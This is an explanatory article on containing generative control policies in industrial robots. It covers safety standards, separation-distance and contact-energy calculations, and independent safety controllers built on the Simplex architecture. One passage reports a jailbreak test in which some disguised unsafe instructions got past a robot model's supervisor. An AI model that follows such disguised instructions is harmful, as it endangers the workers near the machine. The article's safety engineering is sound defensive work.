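# Runtime containment of generative control policies in industrial robots: engineering and regulation

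## What generative control policies are and how industrial robots are kept safe today

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, most often a jointed arm, that moves tools or workpieces in a factory or warehouse. Traditionally, an engineer programs its movements before it starts work. A generative control policy, or policy for short, is a learned model that replaces those programmed movements. It takes in camera images and joint positions and produces the next stretch of movement by random sampling, so nobody can check in advance every movement it may command. Runtime containment means limiting what those commands can do to people while the robot is working, using safeguards that do not depend on the commands being safe.

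### From a taught path to a sampled one

To program a conventional robot, a technician drives the arm to a series of points, stores them, and sets the speed and the shape of the curve between them. A colleague can then read the program, run it in simulation, run it slowly on the robot with nobody in reach, and measure how close the gripper comes to where an operator stands. The arm follows practically the same path on each cycle. Sensor input can change the path slightly. For example, a camera may shift the picking point by a few centimetres, but the programmer sets the maximum shift.

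*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, sorts control methods into five levels. The first is fixed trajectories, and the second is methods that adjust a few parameters from sensor readings. The third is models trained for one problem on one hardware setup. The fourth is "foundational" models, whose broad pretraining lets an engineer adapt them to a new task with little work. The fifth, a generalist that handles a new task from an instruction or a demonstration alone, is still an aspiration. Flexibility rises with each level, but movements become harder to inspect beforehand. On the first two levels a person can read the path, or at least its bounds, before the robot moves, whereas a policy's path does not exist until the model has computed it.

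*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presented a form of this computation that much later work builds on. The method is adapted from image generation, where a network starts with random pixels and removes noise until a picture is left. For a robot, the result is an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the policy outputs all at once.

One cycle runs as follows. Cameras and joint sensors supply the latest few observations, $O_t$. The computer fills a block the size of an action chunk with pure random numbers and calls it $A^K$. A neural network $\varepsilon_\theta$ estimates, given the observations, how much of the block is noise. The computer subtracts part of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats the step $K$ times:

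$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of each correction, $\sigma$ sets the amount of new noise added, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, usually a little below 1. The final result, $A^0$, is a chunk the robot can execute. Chi and colleagues trained their network with 100 such steps but used a faster sampling scheme that needed only 10 at run time, which took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card.

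Training reverses this process. People demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot by remote control. The training program adds a known amount of noise to a demonstrated chunk and adjusts the network until its estimate matches the noise. In this basic method nobody specifies a forbidden region or a safe distance from a person, so any caution the policy shows comes from the demonstrations.

The robot executes only the first part of the chunk before the policy samples again from new observations. Executing more of the chunk makes the motion smoother and more consistent, but the robot takes longer to react to changes.

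Chi and colleagues illustrate the effect of sampling with a robot that has to push a T-shaped block into place. From one starting position, the tool can successfully go round the block on either the left or the right. Their policy went left in some runs and right in others, but kept to one side within each run. This helps performance, since a model that averaged the two routes could drive the tool straight into the block. But it makes safety harder to assess, because a long series of runs on the left does not rule out a later run on the right.

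*Flow matching* also turns noise into movement, but the network learns a direction of travel for every half-formed chunk. The computer follows that direction in small steps, typically without adding noise on the way, so all the randomness is in the starting block. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes in images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. The name refers only to these inputs and outputs, and sampling methods vary. Some VLAs use diffusion or flow matching to form the movement, and others pick action symbols one after another, much as a language model picks words. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes both single-task policies and VLAs as sampling a chunk, applying its first few actions, and sampling again.

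A generative policy can perform its task well and still react too slowly to be relied on to stop the arm when someone is nearby, because it samples and executes several actions from each observation. If each action lasts 0.1 seconds, the robot executes eight of them, and sampling takes another 0.1 seconds, the last action ends 0.9 seconds after the observation it was based on. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers more than 1.4 metres in that time.

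Römer and colleagues describe diffusion policies as black boxes with no guarantee of avoiding collisions, and as particularly prone to errors when the robot's situation drifts away from the training data. They conclude that the missing guarantee keeps such policies out of workplaces where safety needs formal proof. This conclusion applies to a policy on its own, and companies have begun to use learned policies with other safeguards around them.

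### How far the policies have reached factories

The best documented case is from November 2026. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Google DeepMind's model Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. DeepMind reports 96% success and calls the work a pilot. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, citing the technology site Ars Technica, adds that the model runs on cloud servers, with some delay in processing commands, and that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be hard to achieve.

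Xiaomi ran a shorter trial in its electric-car plant earlier in the year. A humanoid with a VLA of 4.7 billion parameters worked for three hours without human control, taking self-tapping nuts from a feeder and fastening 90.2% of them, according to ITZine's *Гуманоидный робот Xiaomi закручивает 9 из 10 гаек на автомобильном заводе*. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports the warehouse-robot company's claim that a VLA in live warehouses halved the number of times a person had to step in because of the robot.

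All these figures come from the companies and measure output. In a success rate, a dropped bracket and a gripper swung at head height would each count as one failure, and a fast placement that passed close to someone's face could count as a success. People do work near such machines. AGIBOT (2026) announced in April that its G2 robots load and unload tablets alongside human operators at the manufacturer Longcheer, but it did not say whether the robots' control policy is generative.

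### What the readiness survey found

Kube and colleagues tried to measure how well published models meet industry's demands. They drew eleven demands from 125 works on industrial robotics, including robustness, real-time performance, and safety and compliance, and divided them into 149 yes-or-no criteria. They then applied the criteria to the papers on 324 models that can handle objects. GPT-5.1, a language model, made all 48,276 decisions, judging one paper against one criterion at a time. It had instructions to extract its evidence and to answer no unless the paper clearly supported a yes.

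The highest-scoring model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, an earlier version of the one in the Mercedes plants, scored 0.12, meaning it met about one criterion in eight. Safety was among the lowest-scoring categories. Only eleven of the 324 models (3.4%) met any criterion under safety and compliance; among the fifty highest-scoring models, the share was 22%. Sirius-Fleet, which forecasts the outcome of actions to catch anomalies early and accepts corrections from human experts, scored highest in that category, at 0.22. About 81% of the papers contained material relevant to the criterion "Reactive, Real-Time Safety", but only one satisfied it.

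To check the scores given by the language model GPT-5.1, an expert scored three of the models by hand and agreed with it on 96.6% of 447 decisions. The expert granted only 31 criteria, however, so always answering no would have produced 93% agreement. The published error rates imply that GPT-5.1 missed seven of those 31 criteria and granted eight that the expert did not. Kube and colleagues treat their scores as a cautious lower bound, but the errors on these three models roughly cancel, so the scores look more like an estimate that could be off in either direction. Under safety and compliance, the expert and GPT-5.1 gave the same totals for all three models (one, zero and zero), and errors of this size could hardly turn eleven models out of 324 into a majority.

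The survey establishes that a buyer cannot expect safety to come with the model. It does not establish that cells with these models are dangerous, because it scores papers only on what they report, and a paper about a policy has little reason to document the safety controller that a factory would install around it. Kube and colleagues recommend layered systems, in which engineers can test verification and "safety gating" separately from the part that generates actions.

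### Hazards, safety functions and performance levels

Industrial robotics has a discipline for building such layers that is older than any learned policy. In an example cell, an arm picks metal brackets from a bin and places them in a tray, and every few minutes a worker steps in to swap the full tray for an empty one.

Work on the cell begins with a *risk assessment*. The engineers list the hazards, or possible sources of harm: the arm strikes the worker's head, the gripper crushes a hand against the tray, a sharp bracket cuts someone, a part falls. For each hazard, they estimate how bad the injury could be, how often somebody is exposed, and whether that person could get out of the way. They then reduce the risk, first through the design (a rounded gripper, no gap in which a hand can be caught) and then through protective devices. They use warnings and training only for the risk that remains.

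Many of the protective devices carry out a *safety function*, a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. If the arm has to slow down whenever the worker is in the cell, the monitored speed limit is a safety function. Choosing which bracket to pick is not a safety function, because a bad choice may delay production but does not immediately increase the risk of injury. A control system is *safety-rated* when engineers have designed and assessed it to a stated level of reliability for a safety function.

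The usual scale for that reliability is the *performance level* (PL) of the standard ISO 13849-1. It runs from a to e, and each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure, on average, in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
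| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in ten million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in ten million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The figures in years assume continuous operation. A *dangerous failure* means that the safety function would not work if someone needed it, for instance because a sensor has stuck in the "nobody present" state. It causes harm only if a person is also in the wrong place at that time. PL d is common in robot cells.

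At the 4% failure rate in the Mercedes figure, a robot that placed one bracket every ten seconds would fail about 14 times an hour. That is about seven orders of magnitude above the PL d limit, although the two rates are not directly comparable because most failed placements would hurt nobody. Even if only one failed placement in a thousand involved a dangerous movement, a safety case that relied on the policy would miss PL d by a factor of more than ten thousand. Better training will narrow this gap but seems unlikely to close it soon. Showing that the gap had closed would probably be even harder, because the model's behaviour changes with lighting, clutter and software updates.

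When a safety function detects trouble, it often triggers a *protective stop*, which is automatic, protects people and allows work to resume in an orderly way. A well-designed cell may make protective stops many times a day as workers come and go. The separate emergency stop is the red button a person presses when something has gone wrong.

Two strategies matter most when people and robots share a space. Under *speed and separation monitoring* (SSM), the robot keeps enough distance from a person to stop before contact, given its current speed. When the worker approaches with the new tray, the arm slows, and it stops if the worker keeps coming. A distance formula determines how early it must react. *Power and force limiting* (PFL) allows contact but keeps its force, pressure or energy below the limits for injury. Römer and colleagues explain that the acceptable energy depends on the part of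 the body, on whether the robot's surface is blunt or sharp, and on whether the arm bumps a person or clamps them against something so that they cannot move away with the blow.

So no arm is safe in itself. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-1, notes in its introduction that it avoids the term "collaborative robot", since engineers can only validate an application as collaborative. Even a gentle arm can injure someone if it is holding a bracket with a sharp edge.

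Most of this equipment works the same way whatever produces the robot's movements. A light curtain trips when a person's leg crosses it, whether a technician programmed the robot's path or a diffusion model generated it. A policy does change the risk assessment. With a taught program, an assessor can cite the program as evidence that the arm never rises above the worker's chest while the tray door is open. A policy provides no such evidence, so unless a safety function enforces the height limit, the assessor has to assume that the arm may go anywhere it can reach, at any speed it can attain.

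### What runtime containment covers

Runtime containment means turning all such assumptions into limits that something other than the policy enforces. The *containment layer* is the hardware and software that enforces these limits. The phrase is descriptive and is not an established term in the standards. The headings of ISO 10218-1 mention neither the phrase nor learned policies, but they do name many of the parts a containment layer would use, including speed limit monitoring, software-based limiting of motion, protective stop, SSM and PFL.

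Infobae reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 includes a method that reviews the robot's reasoning during a task to avoid hazards, and that safe task completion with people nearby rose by 43% in DeepMind's own evaluations. This method may well reduce the number of dangerous commands, but it does not count as containment, which has to work even when both the policy and the review are wrong. The review is part of the same learned system whose mistakes are the problem, so whatever misleads the policy may also mislead the review.

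Containment also does not guarantee that the robot completes its task, since a robot that never moves is contained. Containment can even make failure more likely. A correction that pushes the arm off its intended path may leave the policy in a situation unlike anything in its training data, where Römer and colleagues warn that it is more likely to fail.

Containment also does not rely on assumptions about the aims of the policy or of whoever instructs it. DeepMind has published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test made up of instructions that disguise unsafe requests. With its Gemini 4 Argon model supervising, the system resisted 99.5% of them according to Infobae and 98.8% according to UA.News, so some got through on either figure. A speed limit in the containment layer applies to those commands as it does to any others. It caps how hard the arm can hit somebody, but it does not stop the robot from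 slowly putting the wrong bracket in the tray.

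## Turning hazards into limits that a machine can enforce

In a conventional cell, the assessor can start from the task program. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article on the latest edition of the ISO 10218 standards, Nelson Shea (2025) counts this program as part of the "robot application", together with the gripper, the workpiece and the intended use. The assessor cannot read a generative policy as they would a program, so they start from everything the hardware can do and set limits that rule out movements that could hurt someone.

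### What the arm could do

The worked example is the bracket cell. Its arm stands at the back of a table that holds the bin and the tray. The worker who swaps the trays walks up to the front from a neighbouring bench. The gripper weighs 1.5 kg and a bracket 0.5 kg.

If a technician had taught the path, the hazard list might contain one place where the gripper comes down close to the worker's hands. With a policy, the gripper may come down anywhere on the table. The elbow may swing out over the front edge even while the gripper stays within its intended area. The gripper may also open in mid-air or pick up a knife that the worker left beside the tray. The assessor has less reason to count on the worker dodging, because someone who has watched the arm go left a hundred times will probably not expect it to go right.

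For each hazard, the assessor looks for a quantity that a safety controller can measure, and for a value at which the risk becomes acceptable.

| Quantity | Assumption if nothing limits it | Limit in the bracket cell |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Any part of the arm may go anywhere within reach | The whole arm stays behind the front edge of the table, and the gripper stays below chest height |
| Speed | Top speed in any direction | The permitted speed falls as the worker comes closer |
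| Force | As much as the motors can produce | Low enough for a hand trapped against the table |
| Tool state | The gripper may open or close at any moment | It opens only over the bin or the tray |
| Payload | Anything the gripper can lift | One bracket; the arm stops if the load is heavier |

Position is the simplest of these limits to enforce. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* describes shrinking an arm's working space with mechanical stops on its axes, so that the arm does no damage even after a fault. ISO 10218-2, which covers complete cells, has sections on restricted spaces, limiting motion, speed monitoring and payload settings. New arms should also have more of these limits built in, since the 2025 edition of the companion standard, ISO 10218-1, requires more than 20 safety functions where, according to Nelson Shea, the 2011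 edition required just a few.

The limits also have to let the robot do its job. A rule that kept the gripper 20 cm above the table would protect the worker's hands, but the arm could never pick up a bracket. Where the arm and the worker both need to be, position limits cannot remove the hazard, so the assessor has to use limits on distance, speed and force instead.

### How much distance the arm needs

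Speed and separation monitoring requires a minimum distance between the worker and the arm. Suppose they move straight towards each other, the worker at speed $v_h$ and the arm at speed $v_r$. When the gap becomes too small, both continue at the same speed for a reaction time $T_r$, while the sensor detects the worker, the controller triggers a stop and the brakes engage. The arm then slows at a constant rate $a$ and stops after $v_r/a$ seconds.

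The worker keeps walking all this time and covers $v_h(T_r + v_r/a)$. The arm covers $v_r T_r$ before it starts to brake. While braking, its average speed is half of $v_r$, so it covers another $v_r^2/(2a)$. With a margin $C$ for whatever the calculation leaves out, the separation distance is:

$$S = v_h\left(T_r + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r T_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C$$

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use the same relation, solved for speed, as the conventional baseline for the controllers they propose. Their cell has a UR10e, a common industrial arm, hanging from the ceiling. They assume a human speed of 1.6 metres a second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 metres. The bracket cell borrows these constants:

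| Robot speed | Worker's travel | Arm's travel | Margin | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.70 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.35 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.52 m | 1.10 m | 0.25 m | 2.87 m |

At each of these speeds, the worker travels farther than the arm before it stops, so slowing the arm helps mainly by shortening the time the worker can keep walking towards it. The formula requires 0.49 metres even when the arm is barely moving, so a stopped arm may not restart while the worker is closer than that. A safety controller would measure the distance and calculate the permitted speed from it. The arm may move at 1.4 m/s when the worker is 2 metres away, and at just under 0.6 m/s when the worker is 1 metre away.

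This is a simplified illustration, and nobody should lay out a real cell with it. The formula in the standard, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out, has six terms:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The first three terms match the simplified version: $S_h$ is the person's travel, $S_r$ the robot's travel during the reaction time, and $S_s$ its travel while stopping. Here $C$ means only the intrusion distance, which allows for how far a body part can get past the edge of the sensing field before the sensor responds. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The full method also accounts for changing speeds. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) lists the robot's speed while stopping as a separate quantity, whereas the simplified version uses one constant braking rate. ISO 10218-2 covers the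 separation distance in a normative annex, which anyone claiming to comply with the standard must follow.

In the simplified version, the 0.25 metres must cover the intrusion distance and both position errors. Parma and colleagues also use it to cover sudden changes in the person's movement. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) uses $C$ for the uncertainty of the perception system alone. An engineer who copies a value of $C$ from one paper into another's formula could lose part of the margin without noticing.

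The human speed of 1.6 m/s may also be too low, because the worker at the table reaches as well as walks. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, uses 1.6 m/s for a walking body but 2 m/s for a hand or arm, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). With the higher figure, the distance for a robot arm moving at 1 m/s grows from 1.48 to 1.70 metres. A fast reach could therefore use up most of the 0.25-metre margin, even without sensor error.

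Braking matters even more. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation distance of 0.236 metres for the UR10e at 5 m/s, leaving out the intrusion distance and the error in the person's position. The constants from Parma and colleagues give about 9.4 metres for the same speed. The lower figure is based on the arm stopping in 0.1 seconds and travelling only 5 cm, which is inconsistent because an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm. Correcting this raises the distance to about 0.44 metres, still only about a twentieth of the other result. The designer has to measure how the actual arm stops with its actual load, because calculation alone cannot settle such a gap.

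A light curtain is simpler, since the distance is measured from a fixed plane to the nearest point where the arm could be. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives the ISO 13855 formula as $S = K \cdot T + C$, where $K$ is the approach speed, $T$ is the total stopping time and $C$ is $8(d-14)$ millimetres for a curtain that detects objects $d$ millimetres wide. If the arm is limited to 1 m/s and needs 0.55 seconds to react and stop, a 30-mm curtain has to stand 1.23 metres in front of the hazard to protect a reaching hand.

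For an arm that follows a taught path, "the hazard" is the closest point on that path, but for one controlled by a policy it is the edge of the space the arm can reach, including any overrun while it stops. Each centimetre that the position limit takes off the arm's reach therefore also lets the light curtain move a centimetre closer to the robot.

Fixed zones can greatly reduce how much work a robot gets done. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) recorded six people doing five jobs inside a robot's workspace, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and then simulated how the robot would have behaved around them. A rule that stopped the robot whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres of its base let it complete 6.8% of the movement it would otherwise have made. When the stopping distance was calculated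 continuously from the person's and the robot's motion, the robot completed 59%. These people stayed close to the robot for three minutes at a time. In the bracket cell, the worker is near the table for only a few seconds every few minutes, so even a crude fixed zone might cause little lost work.

### When the arm may touch someone

To swap the tray, the worker has to come closer than 0.49 metres, where the distance rule keeps the arm still. If the factory cannot accept that pause, it can use power and force limiting, which allows contact but limits how hard it may be.

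The usual limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that its contact limits went unchanged into Annex M of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. That annex is informative, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. The limits draw on measurements at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find when the pressure became painful. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows twice the slow-contact limits, except on the skull, forehead and face.

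These limits are cautious because pain generally starts before injury. But by its own account, the specification is based on limited data and may need revision. Also, not all workers are as healthy as the volunteers tested.

A force limit does not yet tell a controller how fast the arm may go. The specification gets from force to speed by treating the body part as a spring. A spring of stiffness $k$ under a force $F$ holds an energy of $F^2/(2k)$, so the force limit becomes an energy limit. When an arm with effective mass $m_R$ (the mass that the person feels in the blow) hits a resting body part of mass $m_H$ at speed $v$, the spring compresses until both move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives the energy in the spring at that moment:

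$$E = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v^2$$

The arm is slow enough if $E$ stays below the limit. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) notes that the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, one without rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that the limit holds without this assumption, because the force peaks at the deepest compression, before any rebound.

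Published values are enough for one calculation. Thumm and colleagues list 0.49 joules as the limit for a blunt contact with the hand, about the energy of an egg that has fallen one metre. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) cite the ISO/TS 15066 value of 0.6 kg for the hand's mass. Zanella and colleagues calculate an effective mass of 5.545 kg for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, without a gripper.

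If that arm hits a free hand at 1 m/s, the spring takes up 0.27 joules, which is within the limit. If the hand is resting on a work surface and cannot move away, it behaves as though its mass were infinite and absorbs all of the arm's 2.8 joules, more than five times the limit. The table lists the maximum permissible speed for the bare arm and for the same arm with the 2 kg of gripper and bracket added to its effective mass, as the specification requires.

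| Blunt contact | Energy limit | Bare arm | With gripper and bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 0.49 J | 1.35 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 0.49 J | 0.42 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Face, trapped | 0.11 J | 0.20 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

The extra load makes almost no difference to a free hand, which is so light that it bounces away. It matters when the hand is trapped, so a speed limit based on contact also needs a payload limit.

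The specification is unclear about what counts as trapped. Kirschner and colleagues found that it first defines "quasi-static" contact as contact with a body part that cannot move, but later adds that the contact must last for some time. An arm that pins a hand against the table and backs off within half a second fits the first definition but not the second. A guide published by TÜV Austria, a testing organisation, classes contact as transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can then withdraw, which would allow this arm the doubled force. An assessor who applies the quasi-static limit instead has to halve the speed for a trapped hand, from 0.42 to 0.21 m/s.

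The stricter reading is hard to avoid when a policy controls the arm. With a taught path, the assessor could show that the gripper descends onto the table at only two points, and fit a guard there. A policy may not keep to those points, so a hand can get trapped anywhere the gap between the arm and a fixed surface may become narrower than the hand. In the bracket cell, this includes most of the tabletop, unless a position limit keeps the gripper well above the table everywhere except at the bin and the tray.

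The arm's effective mass poses a similar difficulty. The specification estimates it as half the moving mass plus the load, but the real value depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues point out that the estimate is too low in some poses, which makes the speed limit too high. An assessor who doesn't know the poses in advance should use the highest effective mass that the position limits permit. Even the data needed to calculate it can be hard to get. Of the four commercial arms that Kirschner and colleagues tested, only one had reliable manufacturer data on its joint masses.

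Published speeds for the same contact differ as well. For a free hand and the same bare arm, the figures of Zanella and colleagues give almost 2 m/s, against 1.35 m/s here. Judging from that speed, they seem to have allowed a force of about 400 newtons, whereas 0.49 joules corresponds to about 270. They may have started from a pressure limit rather than a force limit. Until somebody tests the cell with a force gauge, the lower speed is the better choice.

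Most cells don't track which part of the body is closest, so the arm has to be slow enough for the most sensitive part it could hit, usually the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate 0.15 m/s for the bare Panda if the head can move and 0.10 m/s if it may be trapped. The final draft of the current ISO 10218-2 included a simpler option that treated any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots exceed the force limits at that speed, and that a light robot with a sharp tool can still injure someone. The table above suggests that 0.25 m/s is also too fast for a trapped face, even with a light, blunt arm.

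All these limits apply to the arm's own movement. If the worker swings a hand into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s, the energy is about 0.7 joules, which exceeds the limit, and no robot setting could have prevented it. Thumm and colleagues therefore assume that people do not actively move into a painful contact, and most other methods of this kind rely on the same assumption. It is reasonable, but it depends on the worker being able to see where the arm is going.

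### What position, speed and force leave out

The analysis so far has assumed that the arm is blunt, but the brackets it carries are sharp. ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact and, according to Kirschner and colleagues, advises avoiding sharp contact in all cases. Thumm and colleagues provide limits for sharp shapes, based on experiments on skin damage. Their limit for a body part trapped under an edge is 0.02 joules. To stay within this limit, the loaded arm would have to move slower than about 0.07 m/s, taking about 14 seconds to travel a metre.

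Their limits also show how unsettled this area is. The limit for a free hand is 2 joules from a wedge but only 0.49 joules from a blunt surface. The wedge figure comes from tests for skin damage and the blunt figure from the standard's pain limits, so the difference doesn't mean that wedges are safer.

A hot workpiece is even harder to guard against with such limits. The introduction to ISO 10218-2 contrasts a small but harmful load, a hot metal bolt, with a large but harmless one, a box of paper tissues. A payload limit based on weight would block the tissues and allow the bolt. A gentle touch doesn't help much either, because a burn depends on temperature and how long contact lasts, and a slow arm may stay in contact for longer.

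A dropped part is a hazard even when the arm isn't moving. A 0.5 kg bracket that falls one metre hits with 4.9 joules of kinetic energy, ten times the limit for the hand, and a 10 cm fall is enough to reach that limit. If the gripper releases the bracket from one metre while the arm is moving sideways at 2 m/s, it lands about 0.9 metres from the release point, which may be outside the position limits.

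A spilled liquid can remain hazardous after the robot stops. If the arm handled an open can of solvent instead of brackets, a protective stop after a spill would leave the solvent on the floor and the fumes in the air.

A camera with a trained model may detect some of these situations, but it can miss a spill, so it cannot be the worker's only protection. The remaining option is to restrict the tool, the material or people's access.

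Changing the tool is often the cheapest way to start. In the bracket cell, a gripper with padded sides could enclose the bracket so that no edge sticks out, and a spring could keep it closed if the power fails. The rule that the gripper opens only over the bin or the tray prevents a commanded release elsewhere, but a poorly gripped bracket could still slip out. Some jobs need a sharp tool. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* describes a robot that works with a knife while a person places meat on the table in front of it. The designers use a position limit that confines the arm to a region above the cutting board, because a blade could never meet a contact limit.

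Restricting the material means changing what the robot can pick up. The supplier can round the brackets' edges, parts from an oven can cool before they reach the bin, and liquids can arrive in sealed containers. The table also has to stay clear of anything the robot might pick up by mistake, such as the worker's knife. This measure is weak on its own because it depends on people's habits, and a payload limit detects the mistake only if the object weighs more than a bracket.

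If the edges have to stay sharp, the remaining option is to change how the worker gets to the tray. The worker could pull the full tray out through a drawer at the front of the table, behind a screen strong enough to stop a falling bracket. A switch on the drawer would keep the arm stopped while the drawer was open. The worker would then never need to reach into the arm's space, and the contact limits would matter only for maintenance.

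## Separating the safety controller from the policy computer

A limit protects people only if a device enforces it, and that device has to keep working when the policy computer crashes, responds late or commands a dangerous movement. Most robot cells already contain suitable equipment, so the builder's main task is to keep it independent of the policy computer.

### From the policy's output to the motors

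The policy runs on a computer with a graphics card, either in the cell or on remote servers, as in the Mercedes-Benz pilot. Each action in a chunk gives the arm a target, such as a gripper position 5 cm further left. The robot controller, an industrial computer that comes with the arm, calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there and fills in the steps between targets. Every few milliseconds it sends a new setpoint to each joint's drive, the power electronics that feed the motor. The drive compares the setpoint with the joint's measured angle and adjusts the motor current to reduce the difference.

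The safety controller is separate from this path. It reads the joint angles through its own connections and calculates the position and speed of the gripper and elbow. It measures the worker's distance with its own sensor rather than the policy's cameras. If any of these values goes outside its limits, the safety controller stops the arm through an input on the drives that neither the policy computer nor the production software can override. The same input can also cut the power that moves the motors. Designers can quickly check this separation by asking whether every safety function would still work with the policy computer unplugged.

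Ando, of Panasonic, argues in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* that engineers should treat a model's output as a proposal and leave final authority over motion and stopping with controllers on the robot. Ando would also give each proposal an expiry time, for example 500 milliseconds, so that the robot does not act on outdated ones. An expiry time is useful, but it cannot replace the stop function, because an arm moving at 1 m/s covers half a metre in 500 milliseconds.

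### Why the stop cannot wait for the policy

It might seem simpler to send the "person nearby" signal to the policy computer and let the policy bring the arm to rest. Suppose this adds half a second, because the robot carries out a few more actions before the policy samples again. In the formula for the bracket cell, the reaction time rises from 0.15 to 0.65 seconds. At 1 m/s the separation distance becomes:

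$$S = 1.6\left(0.65 + \frac{1}{2.5}\right) + 1 \times 0.65 + \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2.5} + 0.25 = 2.78\ \text{m}$$

With a direct stop, the separation distance was 1.48 metres. The worker and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, so a half-second delay adds 1.3 metres.

| | Direct stop | Stop waits 0.5 s for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distance at 1 m/s | 1.48 m | 2.78 m |
| Permitted speed with the worker 1.48 m away | 1 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
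| Distance below which a stopped arm may not restart | 0.49 m | 1.29 m |

The delay can be longer than half a second. The 0.9-second delay of the eight-action chunk described earlier would increase the distance to 3.82 metres.

The calculation also assumes that the delay has a known maximum. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that makers optimise deep-learning software and graphics hardware for average speed, so response times vary widely. If the policy computer hangs, the stop never comes, and no separation distance is large enough. By contrast, a laboratory prototype in *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* detected a failed control unit and activated a fallback on a second unit within five milliseconds. In the bracket cell, that delay would add 1.3 centimetres to the separation distance.

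### The Simplex architecture

Engineers developed this arrangement long before robots had generative policies. In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system, and a monitor switches control to a simple, trusted controller before the complex one can cause harm.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist who described the idea in a 2001 article, later explained it with a sorting example. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes one program that sorts quickly but is too complicated to verify, and another that is slow but proven correct. The fast program can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter any. A small checker confirms that the output is in order and uses the slow program if the output is wrong or late. The final list is therefore always correct, however bad the fast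 program is.

No test can show that a robot's movement is correct, because nobody can define the one correct way to pick up a bracket. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover after the complex controller's command. If it could, the monitor allows the command, and if it might not, the monitor rejects it. His example is the Boeing 777, whose backup control software is based on that of the older 747. The aircraft normally flies on more sophisticated software, but it should stay in conditions that the backup could handle.

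In the bracket cell, the simple controller only has to stop the arm. The arm is recoverable as long as it can stop before it reaches the worker, which is what the separation distance measures. The monitor therefore needs no information about brackets or neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly describes the runtime layer as restricting the learned controller's authority rather than making the controller verifiable.

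Stopping is an unusually easy fallback for an arm bolted to the floor, since its brakes can hold it in place. Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a rover and an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps it balanced. Their trusted controller for the pendulum was harder to design than a stop because it had to keep balancing the pole. A walking humanoid has the same problem, because it may fall on someone if its motors lose power.

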